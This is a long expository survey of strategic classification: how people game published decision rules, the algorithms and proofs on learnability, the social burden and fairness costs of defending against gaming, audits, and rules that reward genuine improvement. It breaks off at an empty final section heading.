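# Strategic classification and its relation to performative prediction

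## The game between a classifier and the people it judges

Strategic classification, a topic in machine learning and game theory, is the study of decision rules whose subjects know the rule and change their data to get a better result. A classifier here is a rule that accepts or rejects a person based on recorded features, such as income and debts for a loan or grades and test scores for a university place. Designers usually fit a classifier to past cases, assuming that future cases will come from the same distribution. Applicants who want to be accepted have a reason to change their features, which could make that assumption false.

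*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), which appeared at a conference in 2016 and gave the field its name, opens with an example about books. A pupil's success at school correlates strongly with the number of books in the parents' home, so a school could in theory use that number to choose its pupils. But books are cheap, and parents who learn of the rule can buy an attic full of books that nobody reads. This is gaming, which means changing one's features to get accepted without changing the quality that the classifier should detect.

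The example is a case of Goodhart's law, a principle from financial policy-making that Hardt and colleagues state as "If a measure becomes the public's goal, it is no longer a good measure." Taken literally, the law would make every public classifier useless. Hardt and colleagues instead quantify how accurate a public rule can still be, given how much money or effort people need to change their data.

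Others had applied game theory to classification before, including Dalvi and colleagues, who studied adversarial classification in 2004, and Brückner and Scheffer, whose 2011 model already had the learner commit to its rule first. The early models were zero-sum, meaning one side's gain was the other's loss. That fits an intruder attacking a network better than a student applying to a school, since the school and a good student both benefit when the student is admitted.

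### The rules of the game

The game has two players: an institution that publishes a classifier, and an agent, the person being classified, who may change his or her features at a cost. (They are called "Jury" and "Contestant" in the 2016 paper.) Four things are fixed: a population X of possible feature records, a probability distribution D over X, a true classifier h that marks each record as qualified (+1) or unqualified (−1), and a cost function c(x, y) for changing one's record from x to y.

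The institution, which knows c, D and h, moves first by publishing a classifier f that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) each record. The agent, who knows c, D, h and f, then changes the record from x to Δ(x), which may equal x. The institution's payoff is the probability that f(Δ(x)) = h(x), meaning that its verdict on the altered record matches the truth about the original. The agent's payoff is f(Δ(x)) − c(x, Δ(x)), averaged over D. Since h depends only on the original record, no change an agent makes can turn an unqualified person into a qualified one, so the model doesn't cover a pupil who becomes qualified by actually reading the books.

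An agent with features x best responds to a published classifier f by moving to Δ(x), the y that maximises benefit minus cost, f(y) − c(x, y). If staying at x has zero cost, an agent whom f already accepts does nothing. A rejected agent finds the accepted record with the lowest cost and moves there only if that cost is less than 2, the gain from changing the label from −1 to +1. At a cost of exactly 2, the agent is indifferent and by assumption stays. The 2 comes from the choice of labels; only the cost of moving relative to the value of acceptance matters.

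Hardt and colleagues look for a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the institution moves first and chooses the best rule given that agents will then best respond to it. They call the accuracy of this rule the strategic maximum. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, each side best responds to the other. The first mover in a Stackelberg game can benefit from committing to a rule that is not a best response to the data it ends up receiving.

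In a hypothetical example, a lender records one score per applicant. Scores are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and applicants whose original score is at least 5 are qualified. Each added point costs an applicant 1, and getting the loan is worth 2. If nobody reacted, a cut-off of 5 would be perfect. But an applicant at 3.5 can reach it for 1.5, which is less than the loan is worth. Everyone above 3 therefore gets in, including the fifth of applicants between 3 and 5 who are unqualified, and the lender is right 80% of the time. If the lender raises the cut-off to 7, only applicants above 5 can reach it for less than 2, so it accepts exactly the qualified. This cut-off looks too strict, and it is accurate only because people game it. Qualified applicants between 5 and 7 bear the cost of doing so, which the lender's payoff leaves out.

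### When one threshold is enough

Finding the right cut-off was easy with one score, but with many features the institution has an enormous number of possible rules to choose from. The main positive result of the 2016 paper is that nearly all of these rules are redundant when costs have a certain shape.

A cost function is separable if the cost of moving from x to y can be written as c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}, where every value of c₁ is also a value of c₂. This condition on the values guarantees that each agent has an option that costs nothing. The books example is separable because going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books, and throwing books away costs nothing. The lender example is also separable if lowering one's score is free, with the score serving as both c₁ and c₂. So is any linear cost, where each feature has a fixed cost per unit of change and the agent bears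 the total if it is positive, and no cost otherwise.

Under a separable cost, an agent at x gets in whenever c₁(x) + 2 is greater than the lowest c₂-value among the accepted records. So even if a classifier accepts an intricate region of feature space, the same people get in as if it accepted every record with a c₂-value at or above that minimum. The institution therefore loses nothing by using only rules of the form "accept if c₂(x) ≥ s", and has only the number s to choose.

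The algorithm chooses it from a sample of labelled examples:

1. For each example xᵢ, compute its starting value tᵢ = c₁(xᵢ).
2. Turn that into a candidate threshold sᵢ, the largest c₂-value available between tᵢ and tᵢ + 2. This is the highest bar that someone at xᵢ would still pay to clear. Add one more candidate, infinity, which accepts nobody.
3. For each candidate, count the errors it would make after gaming: the examples whose true label disagrees with whether c₁(xⱼ) ≥ sᵢ − 2.
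4. Publish the candidate with the fewest errors.

Suppose the lender has four past applicants, with scores of 2, 4, 6 and 9, of whom the last two were qualified. The candidates are 4, 6, 8, 10 (the top of the scale) and infinity, and they make 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2 errors. The lender publishes 8. That lets in everyone above 6 and is right about 90% of the whole population; a larger sample would contain someone nearer to 5 and would pull the cut-off down towards 7. (The proof sets aside moves that cost exactly 2.)

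The number of examples the algorithm needs depends on the accuracy and confidence the institution wants, not on how complicated h is. The algorithm works even when h is computationally hard to learn in the ordinary setting, because it only guarantees a result close to the strategic maximum, which may be low. Gaming blurs the fine detail that makes h hard to learn, and no public rule could recover that detail. For example, if every move costs less than 2, any rule that accepts at least one record ends up accepting everyone.

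The problem becomes harder when costs are not separable. If the cost is the minimum of k separable functions, a similar algorithm works, but its running time grows exponentially in k. Every cost function on a finite population has this form, though k may be huge. For general metrics, meaning symmetric distances that obey the triangle inequality, Hardt and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to compute the strategic maximum to within 1/|X|^η for any constant η > 0, even if the institution knows every person's correct label. Their proof encodes 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, in a metric whose only non-zero distances are 1.5, which is worth moving for a better classification, and 2.5, which is not. The difficulty therefore comes entirely from who can reach whom. The theorem concerns near-perfect optimisation, since the permitted gap shrinks as the population grows. It does not rule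 out an efficient algorithm that gets within, say, five percentage points of the best.

### A trial on review spam

Hardt and colleagues tested their algorithm on 7,076 reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network for recommending places. Half of the reviews were spam. They kept the 15 of 60 features that best distinguished spam from other reviews, and set the coefficients of the cost function by hand. Removing a web link or phone number got a coefficient of size 1 because it defeats the purpose of a spam message. Gaining followers also got 1. Adding words or capital letters is easy, so it got 0.1. They compared their algorithm with a linear support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier that draws a flat boundary through the feature space and ignores gaming.

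The researchers gave the algorithm an inaccurate cost function because it would have won trivially with the true one. The simulated spammers' cost combined the linear cost with a squared-distance term, which breaks separability, while the algorithm assumed a purely linear cost with random noise in its coefficients. The researchers also varied how far a spammer would go to get through. Even with significant errors in its cost function, the algorithm beat the SVM once there was a small amount of gaming.

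A hybrid of the two often did better still. It mixes the SVM's weights into the assumed cost vector, and so treats the SVM's output as one more feature that is hard to fake. If the mixture uses only the SVM's weights, the result is the SVM with a shifted threshold, which extends the lender's move from 5 to 7 to many features. This is probably the most useful idea in the paper for an institution that already has a decent classifier, since it can keep the model and change only the threshold.

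The experiment used real reviews but simulated the gaming, with a formula that moved each record to its best response. The paper describes its cost coefficients as "rather arbitrary". The results show robustness to mistakes about cost only for spammers who optimise perfectly.

### Do people best respond?

People mostly don't choose the best response to a classifier, at least once the problem has any complexity. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) ran an online study with 100 participants recruited through Prolific. Each participant had ten hours to divide among the features of a relative's college application, and saw a truthful bar chart of how much each feature counted in the admission model. Each hour spent on a feature raised its score by 5 points for the first four hours, 2.5 for the next four and 1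 after that. Some participants had two features to work on (a résumé and a cover letter) and others had four, with either similar or unequal weights.

| Condition | Optimal answer | Everything on one feature | Other sub-optimal answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, similar weights | 21 | 0 | 6 |
| Four features, similar weights | 14 | 1 | 10 |
| Two features, unequal weights | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| Four features, unequal weights | 1 | 1 | 22 |

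With unequal weights, 6 of 48 people found the best answer. On average, participants gave the most important feature 2.13 hours too few when there were two features and 4.11 too few when there were four, and they gave too many to the least important one. In the hardest condition, 18 people put time into a LinkedIn profile, where every hour was wasted. The study was limited in that nobody's college place depended on the answers and the survey took about five and a half minutes. However, participants had a complete and correct explanation of the rule, which real applicants seldom get.

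Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that clumsy gaming can hurt the institution as well as help it. The institution gains if the people who miss the classifier's threshold as a result are mostly unqualified, and loses if they are mostly qualified.

Suppose that, in the lender's case, only a share p of the applicants who would profit from moving actually move. With the cut-off at 7, the lender wrongly rejects the non-movers between 5 and 7, who make up 20% × (1 − p) of all applicants. With the cut-off at 5, it wrongly accepts the movers between 3 and 5, who make up 20% × p. The stricter cut-off of 7 is better only if more than half of them move. If nobody moves, it is right 80% of the time, the same accuracy as the naive rule when everyone who would profit moved. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, call this failure over-defense, and use under-defense for the reverse, where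 agents move further than a rational agent would. They trace both to people's well-documented tendencies to feel losses more than gains, judge outcomes against a personal reference point, and give small chances too much weight.

Applicants may also use a language model to do the calculation. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, simulated 1,000 agents in each of five settings and had them follow advice from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or GPT-5, none of which was given the decision rule. In most settings, the agents' average score rose about as much as it would under the theoretical best response, though the advice varied more from person to person and spread effort more evenly across features. In lending, however, the theoretical response raised the average score by 0.095, while GPT-5's advice raised it by only 0.002. The lending task had five adjustable features, more than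 any other, while the law-school task, where the two older models' advice came closest to theory, had two. As in the human study, best response describes a crowd reasonably well when the rule is simple and less well as the number of features grows.

### Does a learnable problem stay learnable?

The threshold algorithm could publish any rule, but institutions more often pick from a fixed family of rules, such as linear scores or decision trees, and fit the choice to data. In ordinary learning theory, a family is learnable from a finite number of examples exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. A learnable family may stop being learnable when people can shift their data, even if they can shift it only a little.

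Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024) proved in *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* that if each agent has at most k possible moves, gaming multiplies the VC dimension by at most about log k. But an applicant who can shift a continuous score by any amount up to some limit has infinitely many moves, so the bound does not constrain the VC dimension in that case.

*Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (Filmus, Moran and colleagues, 2026) shows that a family of rules can have a much higher VC dimension once people can move in response to them. In its construction, n people stand on a line, with person i at the point i + 1/3. The family contains one rule for every subset S of these people. For each i in S, the rule accepts the point i plus a small offset whose decimal digits encode S, and it accepts no other points. Different subsets have different offsets, so no two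 rules accept a common point. The family therefore cannot label even two points in all four ways, and its VC dimension is 1. If everyone can move by up to 1/3, person i can reach an accepted point exactly when i belongs to S. The rule for S then accepts exactly the people in S, so the family can label the n people in every possible way. A refinement of this construction gives a single family whose VC dimension rises from 1 to infinity, however short the permitted moves are.

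No institution would publish a rule like that, and the second half of the paper explains why ordinary rules remain learnable. After gaming, a person gets in if there exists a record they can reach that the rule accepts, so gaming adds one "there exists" to the formula that defines the rule. If formulas built from arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms define both the rules and the possible moves, this addition keeps the family within a class of well-behaved sets. Logicians had already bounded the number of different labelings such a family can produce, and that bound makes it learnable. Linear rules, polynomial thresholds, decision trees and neural networks with common activation functions all qualify, as do most distances likely to be used as a cost. The negative result therefore matters more for proofs than for practice, because it shows that low VC dimension alone isn't enough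 to prove that rules remain learnable after gaming.

Gaming can also make a family of classifiers simpler. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers*, find that the drop in complexity can be arbitrarily large, and that universal approximators such as neural networks, which can ordinarily fit any pattern, can no longer do so once people respond. The lender, for example, cannot publish a rule that ends up accepting applicants at 4 while rejecting those at 6, because anyone at 6 can lower their score for free and do whatever the applicant at 4 does.

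### Keeping the rule secret

Everything so far assumes that agents know the classifier, but institutions often respond to gaming by hiding it. Credit scoring is the usual example. Hardt and colleagues thought this a poor defence because rules leak, outsiders can infer them from who gets accepted, and regulation sometimes requires transparency. *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, by Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, defines the price of opacity as the difference in prediction error between a hidden classifier and an open one when agents try to learn the hidden one and game it.

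Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study how many more mistakes an institution can make over a long run of decisions if it keeps its current rule secret. Applicants arrive one at a time, and the institution may revise its rule after each. Because applicants cannot see the current rule, they respond to a weighted average of the earlier ones, much as students look at last year's admission cut-offs. The weight on a rule shrinks by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, with each step back in time. Compared with publishing the rule, secrecy increases the worst-case number of mistakes by a factor of 1/(1 − γ) in some regimes (10 when γ = 0.9) and k_in in others, where k_in is the largest number of different original records that can end up looking the same.

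Hiding the rule does harm partly by changing the data the institution sees. An applicant who knows that no reachable record will pass has no reason to change theirs, and submits honest data. An applicant who is guessing may change their record anyway, and the institution then has to learn from a record that could have started out as any of k_in others. These are worst-case bounds for deterministic learning algorithms, and they assume that some fixed rule would make no mistakes. An institution that had already found that rule and kept to it would lose nothing by hiding it, so the harm is to an institution that is still searching and changing its rule.

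## What defending against gaming costs the people judged

When the lender raised its cut-off from 5 to 7 to allow for gaming, good applicants between 5 and 7 also had to game to get the loans they deserved. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measures this kind of burden and proves that, for a broad class of cost functions, any stricter rule that regains accuracy also increases that burden.

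### Why accuracy has a price

Their measure is the social burden, the average cost that qualified people would have to incur to be accepted. For a classifier f, this is B(f) = E[min c(x, x′) | y = 1], where the minimum is over all records x′ that f accepts and y = 1 marks a qualified person. A qualified person whom f already accepts contributes a cost of zero, while one too far from acceptance to try still contributes the full cost of reaching it.

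In this model, a person's features x give only the probability of a good outcome, such as repaying a loan, and no longer determine whether the person is qualified. Milli and colleagues call this probability the outcome likelihood. They assume that the costs of changing features are outcome-monotonic, meaning that moving to a higher likelihood always costs something, a larger increase costs more, and moving to an equal or lower likelihood is free.

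Every classifier then acts like a threshold on the likelihood, much as a single threshold was enough under separable costs. Nobody changes their record to raise its likelihood above τ, the lowest likelihood among the records that a classifier accepts, so accuracy and burden both depend only on τ.

If nobody gamed, the best threshold would be 0.5, which accepts anyone more likely than not to be qualified. When people game, a threshold of 0.5 also admits some who started below it. Lowering it would add more people with worse than even odds of being qualified, so only raising it can improve accuracy. But a higher threshold is harder to reach for everyone who starts below it, so the burden also rises. Accuracy peaks at the Stackelberg threshold, the institution's best choice when it moves first. Beyond that point, accuracy falls and the burden keeps rising.

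We can use the hypothetical lender to show the size of the effect. Scores are still spread evenly from 0 to 10, but an applicant's probability of repaying is now their original score divided by 10. The loan is worth 1 to an applicant and each added point costs 0.5, so applicants will still raise their scores by up to 2 points.

| Cut-off | Original scores that get in | Accuracy | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
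| 5 | above 3 | 71% | 0.21 |
| 6 | above 4 | 74% | 0.36 |
| 7 | above 5 | 75% | 0.57 |

Raising the threshold from 5 to 6 gains the lender three percentage points of accuracy and adds 0.15 to the burden. Raising it from 6 to 7 gains one more point and adds 0.21. The last gains in accuracy will usually add the most burden per point, because the applicants newly rejected as accuracy nears its peak are almost as likely to repay as not. Rejecting them barely helps the lender, while everyone below the threshold has further to go to reach it.

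### Stopping below the peak

Milli and colleagues argue that institutions should often choose a threshold between 0.5 and the Stackelberg threshold. A university might drop a test that costs applicants hundreds of dollars if it hardly improves admissions. After a natural disaster, the people who qualify for aid are the least able to alter their records, but an aid organisation that ignored gaming would waste money that those people need. People also take time to learn how to game a rule. Self-published romance authors, for example, swapped tips in private chat groups on how to game Amazon's book recommendations. An institution could start at 0.5 and raise the threshold as people learn.

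They also argue from Nash equilibrium, which requires that the lender not want to change its cut-off given the altered applications it receives. A cut-off of 5 fails because the applicants who moved up to 5 started between 3 and 5 and repay only 40% of the time on average, so the lender would rather reject everyone at exactly 5. At 6, the movers started between 4 and 6 and repay half the time, so the lender has no reason to reject them, and at 7 they repay 60% of the time. Above 7, some applicants who started just over 5 can't profitably reach the cut-off and stay where they are, and the lender would want to accept them. The Nash cut-offs are therefore those from 6 to 7.

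Milli and colleagues prove that this holds whenever costs are continuous and every likelihood occurs in the population. The Nash thresholds then form an interval that ends at the Stackelberg threshold, and all the others in the interval impose a lower burden. Brückner and colleagues had already preferred Nash equilibria in 2012, because they considered the Stackelberg rule too conservative when people game imperfectly. However, if a lender cares only about accuracy, can commit to a rule, and faces applicants who best respond, it still does better at 7 than at 6, so the argument for 6 has to be that it imposes a lower burden.

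### Unequal burdens

The burden can be heavier for one group than another. Milli and colleagues call the difference between two groups' burdens the social gap, and prove that in two situations it grows as the threshold rises.

In the first case, the qualified members of group b tend to have lower likelihoods than those of group a. Formally, F_b(l) > F_a(l) for every l between 0 and 1, where F is the share of a group's qualified members with likelihoods at or below l. This can happen even if the groups are equally qualified. Grammatical errors in a job application may suggest carelessness in a native speaker, but a classifier that uses them will also mark down careful applicants who learned the language later. If each unit of likelihood costs α, the gap is α∫₀^τ [F_b(l) − F_a(l)] dl. The integrand is positive, so raising τ always widens the gap. The theorem also covers non-linear costs, provided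 that starting with a slightly higher likelihood saves at least as much when τ is high as when it is low.

In the second situation, the qualified members of both groups have the same features, but any change costs group b κ times as much as group a, with κ greater than 1. The gap is then (κ − 1) times group a's burden. With κ = 1.5, the lender's cut-offs of 5, 6 and 7 produce gaps of about 0.10, 0.18 and 0.29. The extra cost could be time or information as well as money.

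*Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) points out that a common fairness rule, accepting the same share of qualified people from each group, does not guarantee a small gap in burden. Two groups can have the same share of qualified people below the bar, but those in one group may be much further below it.

Milli and colleagues illustrated both theorems with American credit scores. Their data came from the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007), which used records of 301,536 people supplied by the credit bureau TransUnion. They used scores rescaled to run from 0 to 100, and counted people as defaulting if they left a debt unpaid for at least 90 days in the following 18 to 24 months. The probability of repaying rose with the score, as the theory requires. Black borrowers who repaid tended to have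 lower scores than white borrowers who repaid.

They then assumed that each extra point costs a fixed amount α, and computed the gap for thresholds from 0 to 100. The gap rose with the threshold for every α they tried, and rose faster when α was larger. It rose faster still when they also assumed that each point cost black borrowers more.

This evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests. About a fifth of those 301,536 people had no score, according to the Federal Reserve Board. More importantly, the study did not observe anyone changing their score. The first theorem already guarantees that the gap rises when the cost is linear and the two score distributions differ in this way. The empirical finding is that the distributions differ, and the size of the gap depends on costs the researchers chose.

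### A subsidy that backfires

Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, independently studied groups with different costs of gaming, but looked at who suffers from the institution's mistakes. In the simpler lender example, where everyone at 5 or above is qualified, suppose that one group pays twice as much per point and so can move only 1 point. The perfect cut-off is 6 for that group and 7 for the other. If the lender must use a single cut-off, any choice strictly between 6 and 7 rejects some qualified people from the group that pays more and accepts some unqualified people from the other. Hu and colleagues prove that an institution minimising its errors makes only these two kinds of mistake.

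A subsidy meant to help the disadvantaged group can leave both groups worse off. In one example from Hu and colleagues, features run from 0 to 1 and the institution starts with a cut-off of 0.398, which classifies the disadvantaged group perfectly. If it can offer a subsidy, it pays about 44% of that group's costs and raises the cut-off to 0.546. It then rejects some of the group's qualified members, and those who still get in by gaming pay more than before, despite the subsidy. Members of the advantaged group also pay more, and some who had been accepted by mistake are now rejected. Only the institution benefits. Hu and colleagues don't claim that this always happens, and an institution can prevent it by continuing to accept the same people after it introduces the subsidy.

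### How far the trade-off holds

Outcome-monotonic costs are a strong assumption. Hu and colleagues note that a student can raise a test score with a preparation course but can't change last year's grades, and can't get a higher score for free by accepting a worse record of extracurricular activities. Without the assumption, accuracy can rise while burden falls. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026), an institution publishes several linear rules and commits to using one without revealing which. Cautious applicants then change their records only if they can satisfy all the rules, and the cost of a change is the distance between the old and new records. On synthetic data designed to show the benefit, a single public rule was 88.4% accurate, while a set of three reached 99.2% with less burden. On a second synthetic dataset, burden first fell and then rose moderately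 as the number of rules increased.

The choice of measure matters too. At the lender's cut-off of 7, about 80% of the social burden comes from people who would repay but who start below 5, give up and incur no cost. Milli and colleagues accept this because they want a measure that doesn't depend on people best responding, which is reasonable because people best respond so badly. The alternative is to average what qualified people gain after best responding. This average falls from 0.84 to 0.75 to 0.64 as the lender's cut-off rises from 5 to 7, so the basic trade-off also holds under this measure.

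The gap between groups may not grow if it is measured by what people gain rather than by burden, which counts the cost of reaching the cut-off even for those who give up. Suppose acceptance is worth 1 and each extra point costs 0.5. Take two applicants who would both repay, one with a score of 6 and the other with a score of 3. If the cut-off rises from 6 to 7, the first must now incur a cost of 0.5 to get in. The second had already given up and loses nothing. The gap in what they gain shrinks from 1 to 0.5, while the gap in burden stays at 1.5. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that the gap in gains need not grow with the threshold. The claim that stricter rules widen inequality therefore depends partly on counting costs that people never incur.

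Leaving out unqualified people makes less difference. Milli and colleagues exclude them because a loan can harm someone who goes on to default. If the measure included everyone, the lender's three burdens would be about 0.63, 0.90 and 1.23, and the trade-off would be the same. A more serious limit is that nobody in the model can improve. If the effort of raising a score also made people more likely to repay, as in Kleinberg and Raghavan's work, some of the burden might be worth bearing.

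### Random thresholds and audits

A fixed threshold also treats near-identical people very differently. With the cut-off at 7, an applicant at 5.01 incurs a cost of almost 1 and gets the loan, while an applicant at 4.99 incurs no cost and doesn't get it. Zuo and Khalili (2026) prove in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* that any fixed threshold within the relevant range creates such jumps in cost and outcome. They instead draw the threshold at random from a sufficiently spread-out distribution, so that expected costs and outcomes change gradually.

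Unfairness was measured as the largest difference in expected outcome between two people, relative to the distance between their features. On data generated from credit-score distributions, randomising reduced it from 4.421 to 0.100, while the F1 score, an accuracy measure that accounts for both false positives and false negatives, fell only from 0.986 to 0.975. Accuracy fell more on law-school data, where even the mildest randomisation lowered the F1 score from 0.680 to 0.587. It is also unclear how much the original jumps matter to applicants who best respond, because the applicant at 5.01 pays nearly the full value of the loan to get it and is hardly better off than the one at 4.99.

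Audits could deter gaming without raising the bar. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020) is about how to use a limited number of audits to discourage lying. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, let the institution design its classifier and its audits together. In their model, a person stops faking a feature once the expected loss from being caught (the probability of detection times the loss if caught) is at least as large as the gain from faking over their best honest option. An institution that can meet this condition can go back to using informative but easily faked features.

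Suppose the lender keeps its cut-off at 5 and imposes a fine worth 1 on anyone it catches gaming. A caught applicant also loses the loan, for a total loss of 2, so a 50% chance of detection is enough to deter even applicants just below the cut-off. The lender then accepts the same people as it did with a cut-off of 7, and none of them has to spend anything on raising their score.

Real audits cost money and sometimes flag honest people. In the simplest version of Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, welfare is highest with just enough auditing to deter gaming, if deterrence is worthwhile at all. Auditing beyond that point only harms honest applicants. Frequent checks with mild penalties can deter gaming as well as rare checks with severe ones. A firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers few checks and severe penalties, while a social planner who counts that harm would check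 more often and punish less.

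## When a decision rule rewards improvement instead of gaming

In most of the models so far, applicants can change how they look to the institution but not how good they are. Real people can often choose between gaming, which raises only their features, and improvement, which is effort that also raises the underlying quality. A student can raise an exam mark by cheating or by learning the material, and a restaurant can climb a review site's rankings by paying for reviews or by cooking better. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019) work out when an evaluator can choose a rule that gets people to improve.

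### A test and some homework

In their model, an agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several actions. If x_j is the effort spent on action j, feature i has the value F_i = f_i(Σ_j α_ji x_j), where α_ji is the rate at which effort on action j contributes to feature i. Each f_i is increasing and may have diminishing returns. The evaluator (the institution, in earlier sections) sees only the features and publishes a rule that turns them into a score, which the agent tries to maximise. In the 2016 game every response is unwanted, but here the evaluator wants a response of the right kind. A rule that gave students no way to change their scores would fail, because they would have no reason to study.

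Kleinberg and Raghavan's main example is a class graded on a test and homework. One unit of effort spent cheating raises the test grade by 3, one unit spent copying answers raises the homework grade by 3, and one unit spent studying raises both by 2. Dishonesty therefore raises either grade on its own more than studying does. Suppose grades rise linearly with effort and the weights on the test and homework add up to 1. The table gives the gain in the final grade from one unit of effort, with a last column for a harder course in which studying raises each grade by only 1.

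| Weight of the test | Cheating | Copying | Studying | Studying, harder course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

A student does best by studying if the test's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, and by cheating if the test counts for everything. Studying can be the best choice even though it is only the second-best way to raise each grade, because it raises both at once.

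In the harder course, no weighting of the two grades gets the student to study. The student can get the same grades by replacing one unit of studying with a third of a unit of cheating and a third of a unit of copying, which leaves a third of a unit for raising the grades further. At the original rates, the same swap would take 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3 units, more than the one unit of studying it replaces.

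### Why a linear rule is enough

The general version of this test uses what Kleinberg and Raghavan call an action's substitutability, κ. This is the least total effort, on any mix of actions, that raises every feature at least as much as one unit of effort on that action does. It is never more than 1, because the mix can always be one unit of effort on the action itself. Studying has κ = 1 in the original course and κ = 2/3 in the harder one.

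If κ is less than 1, no monotone rule can get the agent to take the action. A rule is monotone if raising a feature never lowers the score and there is always some feature that would raise it. An agent who spends any effort on the action can get a higher score by switching to the mix that takes less effort, which keeps every feature at least as high, and using the spare effort to raise the score.

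If κ equals 1, a linear rule works. The proof uses linear programming duality, which pairs the minimisation problem defining κ with a maximisation problem that has the same answer. The maximisation assigns each feature a value so that a unit of the desired action is worth as much as possible, while a unit of any action is worth at most 1. In the original course, a value of 1/4 per grade point makes studying worth 1 and cheating or copying worth 3/4. In the harder course, neither value can exceed 1/3, so studying is worth at most 2/3. When κ = 1, there are values at which no action is worth more than the desired one, and those values serve as the weights. With diminishing returns, the evaluator divides each value by the slope of f_i at the target, so the right weights depend on the budget and the shape of f_i, although whether such weights exist does not.

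Together, the two halves show that if any monotone rule gets the agent to take the action, then κ must be 1, so a linear rule can do it too. The same argument covers a target that mixes several actions, and a polynomial-time algorithm can find the weights or show that none exist.

The hard problem is choosing which activities to encourage. Suppose that reading and problem-solving are both worthwhile, that each raises a different grade by 3 per unit of effort, and that memorising old papers raises both grades by 2. The teacher can encourage either good activity by counting only its grade, but can't encourage both together, because a student who spends half a unit on each gains 1.5 on both grades and could get the same result from three-quarters of a unit of memorising. With many activities and many such conflicts, finding the largest set that the teacher can encourage together is NP-hard.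 Fitting the weights to past data is also NP-hard in general if the weights must encourage only approved actions. A teacher with a handful of worthwhile activities can check every combination.

### Different people, and a yes or no

The theorem assumes one agent, or many identical ones, who allocate effort perfectly and whose conversion rates the evaluator knows. The college-application study gave reason to doubt perfect allocation. The assumption that agents are identical also affects the mathematics. Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues (2022) note in *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* that Alon and colleagues found non-linear rules more powerful than linear ones when agents have different conversion rates.

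Kleinberg and Raghavan also let the evaluator give any score, whereas a bank has to say yes or no. Ahmadi and colleagues study yes-or-no decisions. In one of their models, a bank chooses which criteria to accept from a list, and each applicant meets the accepted criterion that takes the least effort, if a loan is worth that effort. Meeting it makes some applicants creditworthy and leaves others as they were. If the bank allows no bad loans, an efficient algorithm finds the criteria that produce the most good loans. If it tolerates a limited number of bad loans, the problem becomes computationally hard.

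In their linear model, if real improvement is the easiest way to gain points, the bank does best to keep the true standard as its cut-off, since everyone who improves enough to reach it becomes qualified. If gaming is easiest, a raised cut-off like the one in the 2016 game still classifies everyone correctly, but the bank may miss a chance to get unqualified people to improve.

### Knowing which effort is good

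Kleinberg and Raghavan's evaluator already knows that studying is good and copying is bad. Institutions often don't know whether the behaviour they reward is good. For example, *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) cites evidence suggesting that bonuses for punctuality don't raise productivity, even though they seem likely to.

Miller and colleagues define improvement by its causal effect. A rule encourages improvement if the average true outcome Y is higher after everyone has responded to the rule than before, and otherwise it encourages gaming. In their example, a software company favours applicants with many contributions to open-source projects. Contributing may make people better programmers, or better programmers may contribute more. Both explanations fit the same data, but the company's rule produces better programmers only if the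 first is true.

"Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise" proves that a general method for designing good incentives could also discover causes. Suppose we know that two variables are directly linked but not which causes the other. Treat the second as the outcome to improve, and set the costs so that people can change only the first. If the first causes the second, some rule encourages improvement and the method must find one. If the causation runs the other way, changing the first does nothing to the second and the method must report failure. The result therefore shows the direction of the link, which generally can't be determined from observational data alone. A general method for constructing the outcome-monotonic costs used in the social-burden results could also discover causes, because those costs depend on which changes raise the true outcome.

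Institutions can still run experiments to learn which incentives work, so Miller and colleagues say their results are "not hardness results per se". The proof also assumes a method that works for any choice of outcome and costs, whereas a school only has to understand its own few features. The theorem does rule out getting good incentives from past records and a clever algorithm alone, except by luck.

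An institution also can't rely on dropping every feature that doesn't cause the outcome. Grades don't cause knowledge, but the right weights on grades get students to study. Miller and colleagues give a formal example in which a rule uses only a non-causal feature and still produces improvement, because changing that feature together with a causal one is easier than changing it alone.

Causal features have one advantage when the outcome depends both on them and on something the institution can't see, as Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*. For some people, success depends on the hidden factor. If all of them are willing to improve enough that it no longer matters, a sufficiently demanding rule based only on causal features makes no errors. It still makes none if people become willing to do more to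 be accepted. A cut-off designed against gaming can then fail, because unqualified people can reach it once acceptance is worth more to them.

### Learning a rule when people improve

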